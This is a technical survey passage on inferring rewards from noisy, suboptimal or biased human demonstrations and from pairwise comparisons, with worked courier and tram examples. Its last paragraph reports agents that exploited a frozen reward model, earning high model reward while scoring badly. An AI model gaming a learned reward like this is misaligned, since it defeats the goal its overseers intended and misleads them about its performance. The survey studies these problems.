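For a deterministic expert, the demonstration term falls to H ln(|Π|/δ)/N. Bins have a further advantage here, because small errors in the state barely change a rounded policy's action, and the stable environment shrinks those errors, much as it does during a chunk. If the expert's action doesn't change too steeply with the state, the rounding term also grows only in proportion to H.

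This advantage requires bins that are fine everywhere. Some engineers instead train the rounding scheme to have a small average error on the expert's actions. Cao and Xie construct a stable task in which that average is arbitrarily small, yet the rounded policy loses a constant amount per step, even with unlimited demonstrations. Rounding leads the policy into situations that are rare in the expert's data, where the error can be large even though the average is small.

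A learner can also reduce the rounding term to Hε_q by learning a model of the environment. It uses the model to simulate a whole round from the starting state, then carries out the simulated actions without checking its actual state. This requires enough demonstrations to learn the model as well.

Cao and Xie's lower bounds are of order H(1/N + ε_q) for deterministic experts and H(1/√N + ε_q) for random ones. With 100 bins and 20 steps, rounding alone can therefore cause a loss on the order of 0.2, however many demonstrations the learner has. The proofs cover only learners that build their rule for each step from data up to that step, so they don't apply to a network trained on whole recordings at once.

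## Noisy and mistaken demonstrators

Most of the bounds so far assume an expert who makes no mistakes, or one whose mistakes follow a formula that the learner knows. Real demonstrators go wrong in several ways. A courier may slip at random, at a known rate. A courier who never learned a shortcut is consistently worse than the best possible one. A new courier is still learning, so the early rounds are worse than the later ones. A courier may also make systematic errors that the learner doesn't know about, perhaps because the courier wrongly believes a bridge is closed. More demonstrations average out random slips, but they don't correct for a false belief, which affects every round in the same way.

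### Boltzmann rationality

Earlier sections borrowed the usual model of random mistakes, Boltzmann rationality, which Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. In state s, a Boltzmann-rational person takes action a with probability proportional to

exp(βQ(s,a)),

where Q(s,a) is the value of the action, including what follows it. In some versions Q assumes that the person will act perfectly from then on, and in others it allows for further slips. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best action.

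If one of two actions is better by Δ, the person takes it with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Mistakes are therefore rarer when Δ is larger. With β = 2.4, the odds against a mistake are 11 to 1 when Δ = 1 and about 120 to 1 when Δ = 2.

### Which street is better, and by how much

Suppose a learner infers which of two streets the courier prefers from the majority of the courier's choices. If the courier takes the better street with probability p, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance that the majority of n choices is wrong is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). For a 5% error, about 600 observations are enough if p is 55%, and about 10 if p is 90%. An exact calculation lowers these numbers to about 270 and 3, but the learner still needs about 90 times as many observations at 55% as at 90%.

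Learning how much better the street is works differently. The relevant quantity is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the data respond to a small change in Δ. After n choices the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n × information), and for a Boltzmann-rational courier the information per choice is β²p(1 − p). The factor β² is there because a larger β makes the choices more sensitive to the gap. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the courier nearly always does the same thing. For a gap of 1:

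| β | Chance of taking the better street | Choices that are enough to name it with 5% error (Hoeffding) | Information per choice about the gap | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 600 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 9 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 6 | 0.005 | 22,000 |

At β = 10, the 22,000 choices contain one mistake on average, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that mistake. The choices provide the most information near β = 2.4. So noise makes it slower to learn the order of the courier's preferences, but a learner can't infer their strength without some noise.

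The last two columns also assume that the learner knows β. The choices depend only on the product βΔ, so a courier with β = 2.4 and a gap of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 1.2 and a gap of 2. However many choices the learner sees, it cannot distinguish a careful person with a mild preference from a careless one with a strong preference. This ambiguity adds to the one from potential shaping, but it is harmless for planning if β is the same for everything the person cares about, because the learner still gets the ratios between preferences right.

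*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) drops that last assumption. In its example, someone shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have found it too hard to watch everything at once. The paper's model gives each feature i its own βᵢ, so the demonstrations reveal only βᵢ times the feature's weight, and the ratios between weights are no longer identifiable either.

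Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person in words which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered rewards significantly better than random questions or more passive demonstrations. It works because the request changes what the person pays attention to, which the robot can't do by watching.

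### When a slip spoils the rest of the round

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses, but other slips, such as typing errors, happen regardless of the loss. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who at each step follows a good policy π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. The learner sees only the resulting rounds but must do as well as π* would without the slips. They first assume that the learner knows both η and ν, which should make the task easy.

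The hard case is a chain of H states. At each state, one action leads to the next state, and any other action leads to a dead end that the round never leaves. Two candidate policies agree everywhere except at the last state, where one takes the first action and the other takes the second. Every slip the demonstrator makes before the last state leads to the dead end, and a slip at the last state picks one of those two actions at random.

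A faultless expert would settle the question in a single round. The noisy expert reaches the last state only with probability (1 − η)^(H−1). If 10% of moves are slips, this probability is 14% for a 20-step task and about 1 in 34,000 for a 100-step task. Rounds that don't reach the last state look the same under both policies, so any learner that has only recordings needs exponentially more of them as H grows.

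For a deterministic expert, behaviour cloning that corrects for the known slips nearly attains this rate. Its guarantee is Foster and colleagues' guarantee for a faultless expert multiplied by a factor of order (1 − η)^(−H−2). In a 20-step task, the factor is about 3 if 5% of moves are slips, 10 if 10% are, and 135 if 20% are. In a 100-step task with 10% slips, it is about 46,000. The guarantee therefore weakens only mildly as long as the expert slips less than about once per round.

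The hard case also requires slips that the expert can't undo. A courier who takes a wrong turn and drives back still shows the learner the rest of the route. Noise can even help, as it did when Zhang and colleagues deliberately disturbed demonstrations, though they recorded the actions the demonstrator intended.

The learner can avoid this problem by acting for itself and asking the noisy expert what to do in each state it visits. A slip then affects only the answer and doesn't send the round to the dead end. In the chain, the learner walks to the last state and asks there. If the expert slips 10% of the time, its answer is right 95% of the time, and the majority of three answers is right more than 99% of the time, however long the chain is. With a faultless expert, asking for advice during practice did not improve the worst case.

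Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL. It keeps a weight on every candidate policy, acts according to the weighted mixture, and raises the weight of candidates that predict the expert's answers well once slips are allowed for. It needs on the order of

H² ln|Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

rounds, where |Π| is the number of candidates and ε measures how much the learner's rounds differ from those of the faultless policy. Their lower bound grows with H instead of H², so there may be room for improvement, but neither is exponential.

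A learner that doesn't know the noise needs another way to tell a slip from an intended action. One way is to assume that π* is deterministic, that the slip rate is at most α, and that no single action makes up more than a share ρ of the slips. If α(1 + ρ) is below 1, the intended action is always the expert's most common answer, and the number of rounds needed doesn't depend on H. For a courier whose slips are spread evenly over four directions, this allows any slip rate below 80%. If the slips all went in one direction, a rate above 50% would make the learner mistake the slip for the intended action.

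They also trained small language models on a noisy teacher's worked solutions. One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down each running sum. The teacher's steps were corrupted 20% of the time, and everything after the first error was random, which left about 3 solutions in 1,000 intact. The student learned nothing from cloning these solutions, even with more than a million of them. Two existing methods that query the teacher on the student's own attempts also failed, but the versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Unlike the existing methods, NAIL has the student always write its most probable next word during training, which keeps the student's own random errors out of its attempts. On school mathematics problems, a version of NAIL raised the student's accuracy above its initial 9%, even though the noisy teacher's accuracy was 0%.

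### Demonstrators who are steadily worse

A suboptimal expert can be useful if the learner knows roughly how much worse than optimal the expert is. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, add suboptimal experts to one optimal expert. The learner knows an upper bound ξ on how much less value each suboptimal expert achieves than the best policy.

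Suppose an experienced courier always takes the canal street, an apprentice always takes the main street, and the choice affects nothing later. The experienced courier's choice shows only that the canal street's reward is at least as high as the main street's. If we also know that the apprentice loses at most 0.1 in reward by taking the main street, the two rewards differ by at most 0.1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, only 19% of the reward pairs that fit the experienced courier's choice also fit the apprentice's.

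In the formula for the feasible reward set, L(s,a) is the loss from an action that the expert avoids, and it could be any nonnegative number. A suboptimal expert who takes that action limits how large the loss can be, because the discounted sum of these losses along the suboptimal expert's route must be at most ξ. The most useful apprentice acts quite differently from the experienced courier and loses little by it. An apprentice who copies the courier exactly adds nothing, and neither does one with a very large ξ.

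Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating this narrower set is statistically harder than estimating the set with one expert, and that uniform sampling attains the best possible rate when the additional experts are close enough to optimal.

In many cases nobody demonstrates the best policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most an amount declared for that demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. The set is guaranteed to shrink if the new demonstrator spends a share α of the time on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator tried, and falls short of the best policy by less than α divided by the number of pairs already tried.

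If earlier demonstrators of a courier's task with no fixed end covered 200 of the 400 pairs, and a new demonstrator spends 20% of the time on the other 200, the condition requires a declared loss below 0.001 per step, on a scale where the average reward is 0.0025. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Kim and colleagues give two guarantees for recovering the rewards that would make the best policy optimal. One applies if some mixture of the demonstrators divides its time almost as the best policy would, and their declared losses are small. The other requires that, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator's declared loss is almost exact and rules that reward out. A finite number of demonstrators can meet this condition, and none of them needs to be nearly optimal.

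Common alternatives can fail on the same data. Maximum-entropy methods tend to give higher rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, even when the best policy wouldn't do it. Methods that rank the demonstrators learn nothing from comparing two who are equally good overall but at different tasks. For both approaches, Kim and colleagues construct data on which the error stays above a fixed level while the bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

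The result depends heavily on the declared losses. Setting them requires knowing how far each demonstrator falls short under a reward that nobody knows yet. If a declared loss is too small, the learner discards the true reward, and if it is too large, the demonstrations rule out few rewards. As with a single expert, a constant reward also satisfies every constraint.

### Watching someone learn

A new courier's limit is not fixed, because the courier makes fewer mistakes with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing the rewards the person receives.

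The first result requires only that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their total reward over T choices falls short of what the best fixed action would have earned by at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T. An observer who always predicts that the person's latest action is the best one is repeating the person's choices one step late, so the observer loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. If f(T) is √T, the observer loses at most 101 over 10,000 choices, or about 0.01 per choice. In a task with several states, the observer does the same separately for each state, and the 1 becomes the number of states.

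For every method of estimating the size of the rewards, however, there is a no-regret person for whom the total error grows in proportion to T. A person who finds the best action at once and sticks to it has no regret and leaves the same record whether the second-best action is worth 0.9 or 0.1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a person who chooses by the Boltzmann rule and whose estimates of the rewards become accurate over time. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and works out which rewards would produce those frequencies. If the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards, the average error shrinks towards zero. The person keeps making mistakes, and as in the example of the two streets, the observer can infer from them how strong the preferences are.

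### Biases that the learner knows about

People also make systematic mistakes. They plan only a few steps ahead, expect too much luck or overestimate their control over events. Chan and colleagues build eight models of irrationality, including the Boltzmann model, each by changing one part of the calculation that a perfect planner would use. They then simulate people with each bias instead of studying real subjects, because nobody knows a real person's true reward and so nobody could check the inferred reward against it.

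In small random tasks with 64 possible rewards, a learner that knew the bias exactly often learned more from a biased person than from a perfect one. After 30 observed steps, this was true of every type of bias except one modelled on loss aversion, provided the bias had the right strength. Optimism was the most informative bias.

Their driving simulation shows why. A driver has to merge between two cars, and four possible rewards differ in how much the driver values speed. Telling the four apart takes 1.39 nats of information. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, which reveals only 0.004 nats. A driver who plans only three steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if they value speed enough, which reveals 0.70 nats. Chan and colleagues also prove that in some tasks Boltzmann behaviour fully identifies the reward if the learner has an exact model of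 that behaviour, while perfectly rational behaviour gives no information about it.

The benefit depends on having the right model of the person. When the learner treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more. In many cases, the learner did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength.

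### A model that is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small model error can cause a large reward error, but that under certain assumptions the reward error stays small.

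When actions lie on a continuous scale, a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any model and any set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every state and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. The squared error in the inferred reward is still more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at exactly the recorded actions. This barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but the recorded actions are all the learner sees. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, which seems right, since the construction tailors the bias to data that the person hasn't produced yet.

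The favourable result assumes strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change, both for the model and for the real person. The average squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's.

In the example of the two streets, c is the smallest value of the information per choice, β²p(1 − p), over all the gaps that the learner considers possible. This makes c tiny for careful people, whose β is high. Suppose the true gap is 1 and the courier, in addition to making Boltzmann mistakes, misreads the map in 1% of cases and takes the worse street. A learner that knows β but doesn't know about the misreadings infers a gap of 0.95 if β is 2.4 and 0.46 if β is 10. With a gap of 1, a courier whose β is 10 would almost never take the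 worse street, so the learner explains the rare exceptions by a much weaker preference.

In experiments with grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward, including when they derived the bias from real people's play. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude instead that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and do not establish when log-concavity holds.

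Skalse and Abate also measure error differently, because the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards can be tiny even if the two rank all policies in opposite orders. They first remove the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping, and then scale both rewards to the same size. The resulting distance is 0 if the rankings agree and 1 if one reward is the reverse of the other. They call a model robust if this distance stays below a chosen level whenever the learner fits the model to the person's real behaviour.

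Much of the disagreement comes from this choice. With β = 2.4, a courier who prefers the canal street by 0.01 takes it 50.6% of the time, and one who prefers the main street by 0.01 takes the canal street 49.4% of the time. A model that is wrong by little more than one percentage point can confuse the two. By Hong and colleagues' measure, the squared difference between the two gaps, the error is only 0.0004. By Skalse and Abate's measure, it is the largest possible, because a planner would choose the wrong street every time. If the streets are all that is at stake, the planner loses nearly all of the possible gain, but that gain was only 0.01 per trip. Such an error may be acceptable to someone who wants an agent to avoid serious losses, but not to someone who plans to optimise the inferred reward very hard in new circumstances, where small preferences can add up.

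### Can behaviour alone separate goals from mistakes?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists two ways to get a better model of the person. Researchers can add known biases by hand, or they can try to learn the model and the reward together from the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the second way can't work without further assumptions.

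- Premise 1: A person's behaviour results from a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, with all its skills and biases.
- Premise 2: Observation reveals at most the behaviour, and for any reward there is a planner that turns it into exactly that behaviour.
- Premise 3: Some pairs of planner and reward that say nothing useful about the person's goals are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour.
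- Premise 4: For every pair that fits, there is another with the opposite reward that fits equally well and is about as simple.
- Premise 5: The pair that people would judge reasonable is more complicated than the useless ones.
- Conclusion: Neither behaviour nor a preference for simple explanations, nor both together, can identify the person's goals.

The first premise is little more than a definition. The second is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Behaviour by itself therefore rules out no reward. Whatever an agent then does, there is a reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose. The coin-tossing agent in the tram example lost exactly half, but observing behaviour in a second environment could distinguish the two goals in that example. That doesn't help here, because for any reward, some planner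 produces the observed behaviour in both environments.

So far this resembles other impossibility results that a preference for simplicity usually overcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. They give three useless pairs:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
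- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does

A short program can take any pair that fits, run it to get the behaviour, and build one of these three from the result, so none of the three can be much longer than the simplest pair that fits. How much longer depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest description, but the designer would already have to know which pair is reasonable.

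Premise 4 is the most troubling in practice. A passenger who takes the red tram 73% of the time may like it and usually choose well, or dislike it and usually choose badly. A program that searches for the lowest value is as short as one that searches for the highest. An agent that inferred the reversed reward would work against the person.

Premise 5 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description of human planning would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, both across and within cultures, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. These examples make premise 5 plausible, but the conclusion doesn't need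 it, because premises 2 and 4 already show that simplicity doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If premise 5 is also true, simplicity would favour the useless pairs.

### What can be assumed instead

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few weak ones will be enough for a learner to infer the rest.

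Boltzmann rationality is a strong assumption of this kind. A much weaker one, that people choose the better of two simple options more often than not, is enough to rule out the reversed reward. The declared losses in the work of Poiani and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues are also assumptions of this kind, because they limit how irrational each demonstrator can be. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias is often enough, which suggests that such assumptions don't need to be precise.

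Attempts to assume very little have had limited success. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations of many similar tasks and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

The other reply is to collect different evidence, for example by asking people what they want. Formally, the argument still applies, because answers are also behaviour and a planner could turn any reward into any set of answers. Armstrong and Mindermann note that what people say about their own values can depend on trivial details such as the order of the questions.

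But the assumption that a person answers a clear question correctly more often than not is much easier to accept than a complete model of how that person drives, plans and gets distracted. Comparisons can also settle cases that demonstrations leave open. A courier who has avoided a bridge for years because of a false belief that it is closed will produce the same records as one who dislikes it. The two couriers can give different answers when asked to compare two rounds that differ only in whether they cross the bridge.

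## Comparisons in place of demonstrations

A courier can compare two rounds without being able to drive either one. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out that robot arms with many joints are hard to steer, so a demonstration may show clumsiness instead of a preference. They also cite work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that copied such an owner would drive too aggressively for them. However, each comparison reveals very little about what a person wants.

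### What an answer reveals

In the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers round A to round B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])),

where R is the total reward of a round. This is the Boltzmann model with only two options, and with β absorbed into the units of reward. If the rewards differ by 5, for example, the person picks the better round 99.3% of the time.

The answers can reveal only the difference between the two rounds, because nothing else appears in the formula. Adding the same amount to every round doesn't change the answers, and neither does anything the two rounds have in common. If every question compares two rounds on the same day, the answers can't reveal whether the courier likes rain. But a question can also compare a rainy round with a dry one, which can reveal this preference when demonstrations in any number of environments can't.

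Comparisons can also tell the two tram passengers apart. The learner asks each passenger whether they would rather take the red tram to the north bank or the blue tram to the south bank, although neither journey exists on the present network. The passenger who enjoys the red tram usually picks the first journey, and the one who likes the south bank usually picks the second. Each answer is as informative as a ride after the swap, so about 23 answers are enough, and the city doesn't have to change anything. This assumes that people choose between imaginary journeys as they would between real ones.

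A comparison carries its maximum of one bit only if the learner considered both answers equally likely and the person makes no mistakes. If no two options differ in reward by more than 1, an answer carries at most 0.16 bits. The lower bound of 4,000 comparisons for identifying the courier's policy then rises to about 25,000.

### Which pairs the person compared

The learner often has to use comparisons that somebody else selected. If the rounds can be split into two groups such that the courier has never compared a round in one group with a round in the other, no number of further answers about the same pairs can show how the rounds in one group compare with those in the other.

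Nihar Shah and colleagues studied this problem in 2015 for options that each have their own unknown reward. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao explain in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that the pattern of lines affects the error bound through a matrix called the graph Laplacian. The same matrix gives the large-sample errors for a small example in which ten rounds have nearly equal rewards and the courier answers 900 questions about them.

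| Pattern of questions | Typical error in the difference between two rounds | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| A chain: each round against the next, 100 times | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| A hub: one round against each of the others, 100 times | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Every pair, 20 times | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the chain, the learner can compare the first round with the last only by adding up nine estimated differences, and the errors accumulate. The chain would need nine times as many answers to compare those two rounds as precisely as a design that compares every pair.

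### Rewards built from features

Zhu and colleagues extend the analysis to rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. The learner chooses the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, which is the maximum likelihood estimate. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ (C/γ) √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where C is an unspecified constant and γ depends on the range of the rewards. The error is the root-mean-square error in the estimated reward differences, taken over the pairs in the records. The number of street corners doesn't appear. With three features and 1,000 comparisons of nearly equal rounds, the typical error is about 0.11.

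However, this guarantee covers only pairs like those in the records. If the two rounds in every question climb the same number of hills, the weight on hills stays unknown no matter how small the error is. If one pair in 100 differs only by one hill, the error in that weight can be ten times the root-mean-square error. Coverage is how well the recorded differences span the differences that matter for the decision.

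### Questions with an obvious answer

The factor γ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the better of two options whose rewards differ by D, the largest difference the assumptions allow. (The lemma as printed uses D/2, but its proof needs D.) The bound requires a number of comparisons proportional to 1/γ², which grows roughly as exp(2D). The value of 1/γ² is 26 for D = 1, about 23,000 for D = 5 and 485 million for D = 10. A courier's round can earn anything from −20 to 20, so D is 40 and 1/γ² has 35 digits.

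As with the very careful courier in the previous section, the learner gets nearly all its information about the size of a large difference from rare mistakes. Suppose the courier delivers everything in one round and nothing in the other, and the rewards differ by 10. After 1,000 answers, there is a 96% chance that the learner has seen no mistakes, and a record with no mistakes would also fit a difference of 12 or 100. Estimating this difference with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 answers, compared with 16 for two nearly equal rounds.

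The learner needs far fewer answers if it goes through intermediate rounds. If it splits the difference of 10 into five steps of 2 and asks about each step equally often, about 950 answers give the same precision. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in video games. A comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as one between 10 and 100, so a model learns how much two rewards differ only if it happens to get pairs that link them through intermediate rewards.

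The bound assumes every pair is as unequal as possible, so it is far too pessimistic for records in which most pairs are close. An agent that only has to choose between two rounds also doesn't need to know the size of a large difference between them, but the size matters when it has to decide how many hills a complete delivery is worth.

### Why caution helps

A small average error in the weights does not guarantee a good decision. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example that applies to four of the courier's routes. Crossing the bridge lowers a route's score by 1, and passing the market raises it by 0.1.

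| Route | True reward | Comparisons in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge and market | −0.9 | n − 1, all against the bridge-only route |
| Bridge only | −1 | n − 1 against the bridge-and-market route, 1 against the route with neither |
| Neither | 0 | 1, against the bridge-only route |
| Market only | 0.1 | None |

The learner learns about the bridge from only one answer, which is wrong 27% of the time. When it is wrong, the maximum likelihood estimate makes the bridge look attractive, and the agent takes a route that is at least 1 worse than the best. More comparisons between the two bridge routes don't help, because both cross the bridge. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss stays above 0.1 however large n is.

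Their cautious method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, scores each policy by its lowest value under any weights reasonably consistent with the answers, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Since comparisons reveal only differences, it measures these values relative to a reference, which here can be the route with neither bridge nor market. Both bridge routes score poorly because the weight on the bridge could be very low. But the records do determine the value of passing the market, so the method learns to choose the market-only route, even though no comparison included it. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

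In simulations of this example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimated weights became more accurate by the bound's measure, but only the cautious policy improved, not the ordinary one. Zhu and colleagues also prove that every method loses at least on the order of Λ√(d/n) on some problem, where Λ measures how poorly the records cover the best policy. The cautious method attains this rate when the range of rewards is fixed. The hard cases in the proof have a small range of rewards, so they don't show that the exponential factor is unavoidable.

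### Preferences or scores

Preferences can be as useful to a learner as numerical scores, even though scores seem to contain more information. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) prove that preferences can be statistically as good as observed rewards when a learner chooses options to obtain a high total reward. They measure regret, which is the difference between the best option's reward and the average reward of the two options shown, summed over all questions. With d features and T questions, their method's regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithms. A learner that observes rewards directly has regret of the same order, and no method can improve on it.

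The result depends on the learner choosing its own pairs. As it improves, it compares good options with other good ones, so the differences between them are small and the answers are informative. The exponential factor remains only in a term that grows at most logarithmically with T. For three features and rewards between −5 and 5, that term dominates the bound until the learner has asked roughly ten billion questions, ignoring constants. The bound is probably very loose, since the algorithm had lower regret than rival methods in simulations with only 2,000 questions.

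A learner that already has scores can turn them into comparisons. Suppose customers rate the courier's routes out of ten and give every route a lower rating when it rains. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares fitting such scores directly with fitting the differences between scores given in the same situation. If the model can't represent the effect of rain, the error bound for direct fitting includes a term that more data cannot remove. Subtracting two ratings from the same day cancels the effect.

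But subtraction can also discard useful information. If the routes rated on any one day have almost the same number of hills, the differences between that day's ratings reveal little about how the person values hills, even though ratings from different days may reveal a lot. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Lee and colleagues find that taking differences works better when situations affect the scores in ways the model misses, but direct scores can be better when such effects are small. They note that neither method had a consistent advantage in earlier experiments on Atari games.

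### Rankings and winners

A person can also compare more than two options at once. A complete ranking of nine routes can carry up to 18 bits. The learner may split it into 36 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that this method works, but that fitting the ranking as a whole gives more precise estimates once there is enough data.

If the person names only the favourite, much of this information is lost. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, study a learner that must rank all the options and may reverse two of them only if their rewards differ by less than ε. Let V be an upper bound on the variance of the noise in the person's judgement of each option. With full rankings, the learner needs on the order of (V/ε²) ln(1/δ) answers in the worst case. With winners only, it needs on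 the order of

(V / (P_min ε²)) ln(1/δ),

where P_min is the probability that the option least likely to win does so. Their algorithms match both bounds up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose eight of ten routes are equally good and the other two are worse by about 5. In the version of the Bradley–Terry model for larger menus, a person picks each of those two only about once in 1,200 answers. A learner that sees only the top choice has to wait for these rare picks to find out which of the two is worse, while a full ranking compares them in every answer.

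*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* found that the size of the menu doesn't matter when the learner sees only winners. Alovisetti and colleagues explain that the paper measures error as the difference between the exponentials of the rewards. Rewards of −5 and −6 differ by 1, but their exponentials differ by only 0.004, so the two options count as nearly tied. Alovisetti and colleagues' own bound doesn't apply to a learner that only needs to find the best option, because it can ignore the order of the bad ones.

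### Demonstration or comparison

A demonstration resembles a winner-only answer from a very large menu, since the courier picks one round from all the possible rounds. In a district without traffic, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. Zhu and colleagues analyse demonstrations this way, and the number of demonstrations their bound requires grows with the square of the menu's size. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an analysis without this factor, but it measures error by its effect on behaviour.

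A demonstration is a choice from a very large set of possible behaviors, which makes it more informative if the person chooses well. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calculated how much information a learner in a small grid world would gain from the most informative request for a demonstration and from the most informative comparison. Demonstrations were more informative when the simulated person was highly rational, but comparisons were more informative when the person made many mistakes, even with the same rationality parameter β for both.

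For example, suppose the courier has one favourite among four cafés, and passing it is worth 1. The learner considers all four equally likely to be the favourite. Of 100 possible routes, four pass one café each, and the rest pass none. The learner can watch the courier choose among all 100 routes or ask the courier to compare two of the routes that pass a café.

| β | Bits from a demonstration | Bits from a comparison |
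|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.50 |

At β = 10 the courier almost always drives past the favourite café, so the learner can identify it from the route. A comparison can't identify it as reliably, because half the time the favourite isn't one of the two options. At β = 2 the courier takes a route without a café 90% of the time, and the learner then gets no information about the favourite. A comparison avoids this by leaving out the 96 routes that have no café.

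In practice β also differs between the two kinds of evidence, because driving is harder than judging. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The controls for the demonstrations were made slippery on purpose. For each reward, the learner either assumed β = 1 or estimated β from the person's answers for the other four rewards. Estimating β improved the learner's inferences from demonstrations and did not worsen its inferences from comparisons. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of evidence to ask for, since a learner that overestimates how well someone drives asks for too many demonstrations. Seven people is a small sample, and in most real settings nobody can assign a person known rewards from which to estimate β.

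### Using both

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine Atari games. The agent couldn't see the score. It first imitated three to nine episodes played by an expert, then practised with a reward model trained on comparisons between 1.7-second clips. The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 1,133 to 6,800. In most runs, a program made the comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher score.

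About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations made a large difference in four. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where points are rare, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, demonstrations and the smallest number of comparisons gave better results than 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At the study's rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 take about nine hours, while the demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge took 20 minutes.

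Much of this benefit arises because demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game where there is something to compare. If an agent never scores, nothing happens in its clips, and comparing two of them gives no information about what scores points. The demonstrator's skill also matters. In Enduro, the expert played rather poorly, and the demonstrations made the results worse.

Coverage also explains a failure that Ibarz and colleagues found when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. In three games, the agent learned behaviour that got high reward from the model but scored badly. When people or the program kept comparing new clips during training, their answers corrected such errors.

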